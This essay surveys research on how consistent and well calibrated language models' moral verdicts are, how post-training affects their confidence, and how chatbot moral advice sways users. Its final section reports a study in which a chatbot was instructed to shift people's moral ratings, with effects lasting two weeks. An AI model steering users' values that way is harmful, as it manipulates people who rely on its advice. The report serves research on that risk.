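Language models usually keep their moral verdicts when someone makes small edits to a dilemma, but often reverse them when the question changes form, such as from "Should I leave?" to "Should I stay?" Such reversals can show that a model is overconfident even if nobody knows which verdict is right.

Suppose exactly one of two options is right, and a model judges many dilemmas in two equivalent wordings. Whenever its two verdicts conflict, one of them must be wrong. If they conflict on a share r of the dilemmas, at least r / 2 of all its answers are wrong:

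accuracy ≤ 1 − r / 2

A model that reverses on 20% of dilemmas can't be right more than 90% of the time, so an average confidence of 95% would be too high whatever the moral truth is. To be calibrated at 95%, it can reverse on at most 10%. A low reversal rate doesn't show that the confidence is justified, because a model that never reverses could still be wrong every time.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

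This argument applies only if both wordings ask the same moral question. Swapping the order of the options, relabeling A and B as 1 and 2, or mentioning the weather shouldn't change a verdict. But changing a word or two can change the moral question. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. Models largely rated the two as equally moral, when their ratings should have changed with the wording.

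Some well-known "framing effects" compare cases that differ in their facts as well as their wording. *A moral Turing test* describes people as more willing to divert a trolley toward one person than to push someone in front of it, as in the footbridge dilemma. Someone who treats these cases differently may simply think pushing is worse.

A narrator's own comments fall in between. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" adds no new event to the story, but other people's opinions are some evidence about who was at fault.

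### 2,939 posts, each rewritten eleven ways

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two point-of-view versions removed the forum's jargon and told the story in the first or third person.
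- Six versions added a comment meant to sway the verdict, such as "I feel like I messed up here".

Four models then gave verdicts that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed. The researchers compared each of the 129,156 verdicts with the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

They also tested 100 of the original posts with only the instructions changed. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system message (where developers usually put standing instructions), or gave no instructions and had another model sort the free-text replies. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

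| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Persuasive comment | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 |
| Instructions in system message | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 |
| No change, any disagreement in three runs | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 |

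GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of posts, but changed 39% of its verdicts when nearly identical instructions were moved to the system message. A researcher who only repeated the question would have thought its verdicts very firm.

Even trivial edits seem to reverse some of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the surface reversals to ordinary inconsistency. They do so because the average reversal rate, 7.5%, lies within the range in the last row. But that row counts every post on which any of three runs differed, and a single extra run would depart from the usual verdict only about a third to two thirds as often. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3 to 2.6% of posts, well below the 7.3% reversed after surface edits.

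The point-of-view result is harder to interpret because the answer labels changed along with the story. For example, the forum's label for a blameless narrator also means that the other party is at fault, while the label in the first-person version means only that the narrator is not in the wrong. The third-person version changed 27.3% of verdicts, but the first-person version changed 21.3% even though the original posts were already in the first person. Much of the effect may therefore come from the labels and the missing jargon.

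If all these versions are the same question in different words, the average reversal rate of 24.3% means that the models can be right at most about 88% of the time. Their explanations didn't become more tentative, and in the third-person version they sounded slightly more certain, with less than one extra marker of confidence per 1,000 words.

The figures for changed instructions probably overstate how often verdicts would change on typical posts. The researchers chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common, which gives extra weight to the less stable verdicts. The figures for free-text replies also include sorting errors, since the sorting model agreed with human raters on only about half of a sample. Still, four models that reason before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

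Some changes of verdict matter more than others to the person asking. Across the eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was to blame. A rewrite therefore reversed that judgment about 7% of the time.

### Do reversals cluster in hard cases?

In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, how often a verdict changed varied with whom it blamed. Verdicts that blamed no one changed 54.0% of the time and verdicts that blamed everyone changed 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for those that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other party. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not compare reversals with the votes of Reddit users, so their study can't show whether models reverse more often where people are divided.

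The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, these rates imply that at least 18% of all verdicts changed, which conflicts with the reported 12.4%.

Models also reversed more often on posts where their verdicts were already inconsistent. The researchers ran 200 posts 15 times each and found that correlations between inconsistency and reversals ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from an analysis that used separate runs to measure inconsistency and reversals. Even on posts where a model nearly always repeated its verdict, the predicted reversal rate was 15 to 25%.

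### "No" to leaving and "no" to staying

404 Media gives a simple example of a reversal. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the meeting to help? Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? Someone who prefers not to act might answer "no" and then "yes", but answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models are biased both toward inaction and toward answering "no". *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's four experiments. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. Both groups were given 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such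 as whether to save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They were also more likely to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same choice required a "yes", a bias that people did not show. In the other nine problems, the models gave the altruistic answer more often than people did.

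The models showed both biases again in the second experiment, which had 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The models also showed both biases in the third experiment, which used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction can be a defensible moral view, but a preference for the word "no" can't. The last experiment suggests that post-training contributes to both preferences, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases, while the version without post-training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

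The bias toward "no" may extend beyond these dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, as people often do in surveys, and found that they favored "no" even when "no" meant agreeing. In English, rewording a neutral A/B question as a yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%, depending on the model.

### What pulls newer models toward an answer?

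A model may answer "no" because of a bias toward the word itself, toward the option listed last, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten newer models, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The study varied whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were labeled yes/no or with neutral labels such as A and B.

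Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the strongest bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"). A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option for 0.21. Some of its answers were unusable, so the exact figure is uncertain. With extended reasoning, the bias shrank by 0.70.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias on yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, at 0.42 on the same kind of scale. A bias against the word "yes" could hide this tendency in yes/no questions.

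Huang also measured which way each model leaned without asking for a choice. Each model rated both courses of action on several scales, and the difference between the ratings gave its stance θ, from −1 to 1. A simple formula then describes its choices under two opposite wordings:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, m is how far the wording shifts the model's stance, and a small s means the model chooses decisively. If m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model with a strong stance of 0.8 chooses the same option more than 99% of the time under both wordings. A model with a stance of only 0.05 chooses it 92% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other.

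Huang found this pattern in the models' answers, and wording affected the answers most when a model was close to a tie. A reversal is therefore some evidence that the model had only a weak preference between the options, even if it answered decisively under each wording.

Many reversals also seem to come from the answer format. When models stated their decisions in their own words, they clearly committed to one side in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. In a typical model, the stances in these replies correlated at 0.87 with the ratings.

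### Scenarios that confuse people too

Models can look unstable because a test is badly written. The study with the convicted prisoners changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios. Dillion and colleagues object that some of the new versions made little sense, such as one in which someone "closed the elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in". They asked people to rate how confusing the scenarios were on a seven-point scale. The study's versions averaged 2.70, while those that Dillion and colleagues had reworded themselves averaged 1.58. People also disagreed more about how moral the confusing scenarios were.

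The models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on that study's reworded scenarios than on its originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which could be due to chance. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the data are also compatible with no reduction. The 72 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues reworded support the objection more strongly. The gap there was only 0.08 points, although the edits changed the moral facts.

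This reply doesn't explain the reversals on yes/no questions or Reddit posts. Dillion and colleagues did not test changes that preserve meaning, and people had no comparable trouble with Cheung and colleagues' reworded questions. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten Reddit posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

Larger models may change their verdicts less when a question is reworded. Dillion and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which larger models were generally less sensitive to wording and formatting than smaller ones. Neither study was specifically about moral judgment, and Huang found that neither size nor release date predicted which biases a model had.

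### People react to wording as well

Demanding perfect stability from models would be unfair, because people don't achieve it either. Shou and colleagues changed people's choices just by replacing "will" with a probability of 100%, and people in the kidney experiments departed from their usual answer to a hard pair about 12 to 14% of the time. By that standard, it is unremarkable for models to change 7.5% of their verdicts after a surface edit, though the tasks are very different.

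The bias toward "no" is a clearer failure, because people answered the same dilemmas without it. There is no human comparison for the point-of-view versions. People might also judge a story differently when "the main person" replaces "I". A fair test would give them the same rewrites and labels.

### Three reversals in ten wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a model about one dilemma in ten equivalent wordings, many times each. Under seven wordings it chooses A 99% of the time, and under the other three it chooses B 99% of the time. Its overall share of A is:

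0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70

| What the user does next | Chance of the same verdict |
|---|---|
| Repeats the question exactly | 98% |
| Picks another of the ten wordings at random | 53% |

The model's question-form consistency, the measure from MoralChoice that runs from 0 to 1, would be only about 0.19.

The model's behavior supports at most about 70% confidence in A, because about 70% of its answers are right if A is right, and only about 30% are if B is right. The 99% measures how consistently the model gives the same answer under one wording.

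Even the 70% is imprecise. If the ten wordings are a random sample of the ways to ask, the true share of wordings that lead to A could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. Adding new wordings would narrow this range, but asking each existing one another thousand times wouldn't.

The researcher should also check what the three reversing wordings have in common. If "no" means B in those three and A in the other seven, the model may just be answering "no" every time. With five wordings of each kind, a model that always answers "no" would choose A half the time, so its answers would be no evidence that it prefers either option.

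## What makes a model more or less certain, and can it be changed?

Post-training often makes a language model more certain without making it more accurate. Researchers can undo some of this added certainty. On moral questions, though, they have mostly brought models' average choices closer to people's, which doesn't necessarily give models the right amount of doubt.

### How a slight majority becomes near certainty

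In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to score answers as they would, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how this can exaggerate small differences. If every answer on one side scores higher than every answer on the other by the same gap, the ideal result of training is:

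new odds = old odds × exp(β × gap)

β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model is evenly split on the dying mother's request, and 55% of raters prefer answers that refuse. A standard reward model would score those answers higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

| β | Probability of "refuse" after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

With β at 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, and with β at 20 it hardly ever gives the other answer.

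Dierking and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end of six cultural scales, such as individualism against collectivism. With supervised training, the models soon chose the favored side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. They also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed to recognize which answer belonged to which side. Brief extra training on recognition raised both abilities in Llama from near zero to over 90%, while its usual answers stayed mostly one-sided. This suggests that the two failures are linked, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The experiments show what one-sided training can do, but real post-training combines many aims, so they don't measure how one-sided any commercial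 model has become.

A second mechanism appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO never stops pushing the two answers apart. The push is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m is the scaled margin by which training has raised the better answer over the worse one. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, but never reaches zero. Long training can therefore keep raising a model's confidence even when the model has learned nothing new about the question.

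### Calibration before and after

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites early studies, from 2022 and 2023, by Kadavath and colleagues and by OpenAI, in which training on human feedback narrowed a model's range of answers and harmed its calibration. The paper also compares two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and finds that the chat version was more sensitive to rewording than the version without post-training.

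Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 22,267 factual questions. They counted "confident errors", wrong answers that a model gave an average token probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Confident errors, before | Confident errors, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
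| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Some of the increase comes from the chat format, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their original versions when given the same bare prompts. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in the main comparison, which would have worsened calibration even if confidence had stayed the same. All five models are small by current standards.

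Post-training also made repeated sampling less useful for judging whether a model's answers were right. A measure of how much the sampled answers differed in meaning separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after, about the same as guessing. If the same happens with moral questions, getting the same verdict from a model each time is little evidence that the verdict deserves confidence.

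*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that post-trained models are worse calibrated than the base models they came from when asked to state their confidence as a number, with or without the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also argues that the usual tests contribute to overconfidence by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing.

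However, post-training doesn't have to leave stated confidence poorly calibrated. Reasoning models also go through extensive post-training, yet on the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The two groups differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which part of the training helped.

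### What training does to moral verdicts

Most of this evidence is about factual questions. On moral questions, Cheung and colleagues linked biases toward inaction and toward answering "no" to post-training, but in only one family of models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, warn that differences in bias between models could come from the original training, later training, or chance.

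*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal activity of 14 models, half with post-training and half without. Models without post-training already had distinct patterns of activity for moral themes such as care and loyalty. Post-training changed these patterns differently in different model families, but these results don't show how it affects certainty.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet give clearer evidence in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), because they tested one model before and after training it on moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of its own answers, and training rewarded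 the better arguments.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, on MoralChoice's hard dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Recognizes a hard dilemma as ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

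The model became more decisive and consistent, but no better at judging. Training rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, so the model may have learned what a convincing verdict sounds like. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also reduced order reversals to 2.1% without training, by putting four chosen examples in the prompt, but the same examples raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. A low reversal rate is therefore fairly easy to produce, and a model that has one can still readily accept the user's framing.

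### Thirty-two models at the crossing

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, studied moral confidence on a larger scale. They gave 32 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families 9,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars, 1,000 for each of the nine features in the Moral Machine experiment. In one dilemma, two girls, a boy and two women die in Case 1, and five elderly people die in Case 2. The researchers began each model's reply with "Case" and measured the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2".

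Their measure of confidence is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gives to the more likely number. A probability of 90% scores 0.64, and 60% scores 0.04.

Confidence varied more between models than between features of the dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident whatever the dilemma was about, and Llama models were less so. A few models, such as the very small Qwen3-0.6B, varied a lot from one feature to another. People strongly favor saving more lives but split almost evenly on whether the car should swerve, whereas most models had similar confidence on both.

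Kwon and colleagues conclude that a model's design and training influence its confidence more than the moral question does. That fits the data, but none of the 32 models was tested both before and after post-training, so the study can't separate the effects of design, original training and post-training. The comparison with people is also indirect, because people's votes measure how much they disagree with each other rather than how much doubt each person feels.

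### Adding noise to a model's attention

As a model processes a dilemma, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of these weights to zero. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep a model from relying too much on any one connection. Kwon and colleagues left it on while the models answered, at rates of 5% and 10%.

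They then measured how far each model's preferences were from people's. For each of the nine features, they calculated the same effect that Awad and colleagues used for people, such as 0.49 for sparing the young, and combined the differences:

distance = √Σ (human effect − model effect)²

| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance with 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.550 |
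| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.312 | 1.289 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.379 | 1.428 |

If Llama-3.1-70B were equally far off on all nine features, its error on each would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.18. At 10% dropout, 24 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one did not change.

To find out what dropout had done to the models' uncertainty, the researchers split it into two parts. Let p be the probability of "1" in a given dilemma, and H the entropy of a two-way choice:

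- Total entropy is H(average p), the entropy of the model's average answer across dilemmas.
- Conditional entropy is the average of H(p), or how unsure the model is within each dilemma.
- Mutual information is the first minus the second, and shows how much the answer depends on which dilemma the model is reading.

Dropout clearly raised total entropy and mutual information but hardly changed conditional entropy. Models whose mutual information rose more also tended to move closer to people in their decisions. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing models' overconfidence makes their decisions more like human ones.

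### Did the models become less sure?

Two imaginary dilemmas illustrate another possible explanation. Choosing Case 1 spares the young in the first, and choosing Case 2 spares them in the second. A model starts out favoring the number "1" in both, regardless of who is in the road.

| | P("1"), first dilemma | P("1"), second dilemma | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
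| Original model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Less sure of each case | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| No longer favors "1" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the last row, conditional entropy stays the same while the other two measures rise, which is the pattern Kwon and colleagues found. Conditional entropy would have risen if dropout had made the model less sure of each case. The model in that row is as confident as before in both dilemmas, but it no longer chooses by number.

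This would also explain why the models moved closer to people. The original model spares the young half the time on average, an effect of 0, while the model in the last row spares them 90% of the time, an effect of 0.8. People's effect is 0.49, so the gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.31 without the model becoming any more uncertain.

Total entropy depends only on the average probability of "1", so it can rise only if that average moves toward 50%. If the order of the cases is random, a model that decides by who is in the road will choose each number about half the time. In that case, a total entropy well below 1 bit suggests that the model favors one number or position, and a rise suggests that dropout weakened this preference.

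Such preferences are common. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted their results, and that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers. When Kwon and colleagues tried "Option A/B", most of the improvement remained, although for Llama-3.2-3B it shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. But a model that favors whichever option comes first would still do so under the new labels. A better check would be to present every dilemma in both orders, average the results, and test whether dropout still helps.

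Some models may have become less sure and others more sure, leaving average conditional entropy unchanged. Even so, the results don't support the claim that dropout works by making models less confident about individual cases.

A smaller distance from people can also be easy to achieve. A model that chose by coin toss would have an effect of 0 on every feature. People's three strongest effects are all at least 0.49, so this model's distance from people would be at least √(3 × 0.49²) ≈ 0.85. Without dropout, only four of the 32 models had a distance below 0.85, so some of the others may have been further from people than a model choosing at random.

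Kwon and colleagues also compared the answers of Qwen3-1.7B, the model that improved most, with the choices of three people on 100 questions. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. A model that always gave each option a 50% probability would have had an error of at most 0.25.

The distance also doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't use the models' confidence. A model could spare the young in 74.5% of dilemmas, matching people's effect of 0.49, and give each of those choices a probability of 99%. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare the model's confidence on each dilemma with an outcome for that dilemma, such as the share of people who made the same choice.

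Kwon and colleagues are cautious about using dropout in practice because it moved some models further from people on features such as age and species. It can also make decisions more variable, which may be dangerous when the stakes are high. They would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from their training data.

### Learning from divided votes

Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024). They trained three small models on two datasets from *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020). One contains 625,000 judgments on 32,000 real-life stories, many of which divided the people who judged them. The other contains 10,000 pairs of actions, with people's judgments of which action in each pair was less ethical.

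One of their measures was cross-entropy, which for a two-way question is:

loss = −[h ln m + (1 − h) ln (1 − m)]

Here h is the share of people who chose an option and m is the probability that the model gives it. If 60% of people chose it, a model that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 1.23. A model that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693 on any question.

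| Model | Pairs, before | Pairs, after | Stories, before | Stories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

All three models improved on both tasks. But on the pairs, they started worse than a constant guess of 50%, and only Llama ended up better. The models could have made much of that gain by becoming less overconfident, without learning which pairs divide people. A second measure, based on the number of votes for each answer, improved by 5% to 32%. BERT and RoBERTa, two older kinds of language model, still had lower cross-entropy. Senthilkumar and colleagues did not test whether the training harmed other abilities.

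One of their examples shows how much the standard matters. Four in five people thought that being angry at a boyfriend for his distrust was less ethical than posting amateur piano work online. Mistral gave the piano post a 95% chance of being the worse action, while GPT-4o, which the researchers used for comparison, put the chance that the anger was worse at 99.8%. GPT-4o did very well by the majority standard, but its loss measured against the share of people who agreed was about 1.25, worse than if it had given each action a 50% chance.

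Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer to survey questions about politics, religion and culture. The kidney experiments lacked this information because they trained models on one person's decision at a time. Jo compared the model's answers with people's using a measure similar to the distributional gap that also accounts for how far apart the answers are on a scale.

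| Method | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Training on human percentages, new questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last method is impractical as a remedy because it uses the human answers to each question to set the temperature. Training did almost as well on questions the model had never seen, but more than half of the improvement (0.05 of 0.09) could be achieved just by changing the temperature across all questions. The remaining 0.04 is better evidence that the model had learned something about particular questions. Training on one topic usually helped with others too. For example, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

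The training also made the model less accurate on general knowledge. A separate version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became more accurate on general knowledge but worse at creative writing. It cut off about a third of its short stories early, and in one joke it asked why the scarecrow had won an award but didn't give the punchline. The side effects could differ in a larger model, and neither set of questions consists of moral dilemmas.

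Dierking and colleagues propose changing post-training so that the developer chooses how often each perspective should appear. Training then penalizes the model for departing from that mix while still rewarding good answers. In two preliminary tests, the model's answers moved closer to the chosen mix. However, the method pools answers across many questions, so a model could meet a 50 to 50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, without being unsure about any of them. Value-profile prompting can also produce varied answers without making the model unsure, since the variation comes from the instructions.

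### Training a model to report its confidence

Training can improve confidence more directly when answers can be checked. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B further on seven tasks and on evaluating its own answers. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, restored calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged. More reinforcement learning improved accuracy but did little to improve discrimination. Accuracy on school math also depended on the choice of training examples. It fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the model imitated the original solutions, but rose to 94.6% when it learned from its own correct ones.

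*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes a method that spreads out a model's answers on new questions without requiring the correct answers. It improved calibration on factual questions, especially on subjects outside the training data. The method assumes that overconfidence is the main problem, so on moral questions it might also make a model less sure that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

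Huang and colleagues instead limit how far DPO can push two answers apart, and set the limit lower where the original model was unsure. After one pass through the training data, this reduced confident errors only from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, there were 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 under ordinary DPO, and accuracy was nearly four points higher, so the method mostly prevents further damage. Prompting did not work well either. Telling a Llama model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of its confident errors but preserved only 65.2% of its correct answers.

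All of these factual methods judge confidence by whether answers are correct. To train stated moral confidence, a developer would have to choose another standard. One option is to ask the model how likely a randomly chosen person is to agree with its verdict, then score the reply with the Brier score. Suppose 60% of people agree:

- if the model states 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
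- if it states 98%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.02² + 0.4 × 0.98² ≈ 0.38

Since lower scores are better, the model does best by stating the true share. It could learn to do this without changing its verdict or varying it between users, and developers would need only one person's answer to each of many dilemmas. But it would be learning to report how popular a view is, and the 1958 poll on interracial marriage shows how wrong a popular view can be.

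A developer could instead reward the model for predicting whether its verdict will stay the same when the question is reworded. This requires no human votes, but it would reward the model for sticking to its verdicts even when they are wrong. The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows that a model can become much more consistent while its moral judgment stays the same or gets worse.

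## What does miscalibrated moral advice do in decision support?

People often adopt the moral verdict a chatbot gives them and underestimate how much it influenced them, so an overconfident model can make its users overconfident. When an organization uses a model's confidence to decide which cases need human review, overconfidence lets mistakes go unreviewed, and underconfidence makes people spend time checking answers that were fine.

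### Advice about pushing a stranger

In December 2022, two weeks after its release, ChatGPT gave contradictory answers when researchers asked in different words whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, showed these answers to Americans before asking them about a trolley dilemma. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

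In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of participants who read ChatGPT's advice to sacrifice the stranger thought pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against doing so. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. The judgments they said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had read, so many must have underestimated its influence.

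The researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. People who ignored the advice may have been less likely to remember it, in which case the effect would be smaller among all participants.

In a follow-up experiment from May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for its influence on people's moral judgments. They removed the argument from some of the answers and analyzed 1,269 people's judgments of the footbridge dilemma (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025).

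| Advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

A recommendation without reasons influenced people as much as one with reasons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a painful choice and justify their judgment afterwards. Every participant received advice, so the 43-point gap in the first row is between people given opposite recommendations. It doesn't show how far either recommendation moved people from their original view.

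Later research suggests that this influence is common but not universal. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 participants in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence.

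Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put 18 trolley-style dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some answered in a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer to each dilemma and chose an unpopular one on 12 of them. Others heard these answers from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. When the voice added a sentence or two of reasoning, it had more influence, close to that of the actors. This conflicts with the finding that arguments make no difference, but the scoring is hard to interpret. The researchers count closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, but someone who ignored the AI should also answer much like the control group.

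Deliberate persuasion by a chatbot can have lasting effects on moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

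The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their control scenarios are a weak check because ratings of those scenarios already averaged near the middle of the scale.

### Do people notice when an advisor is unsure?

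Krügel, Venerina, Teng and their colleagues did not compare confident moral advice with doubtful advice. The best evidence on how users respond to a model's doubt comes from factual questions.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the usual explanations, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

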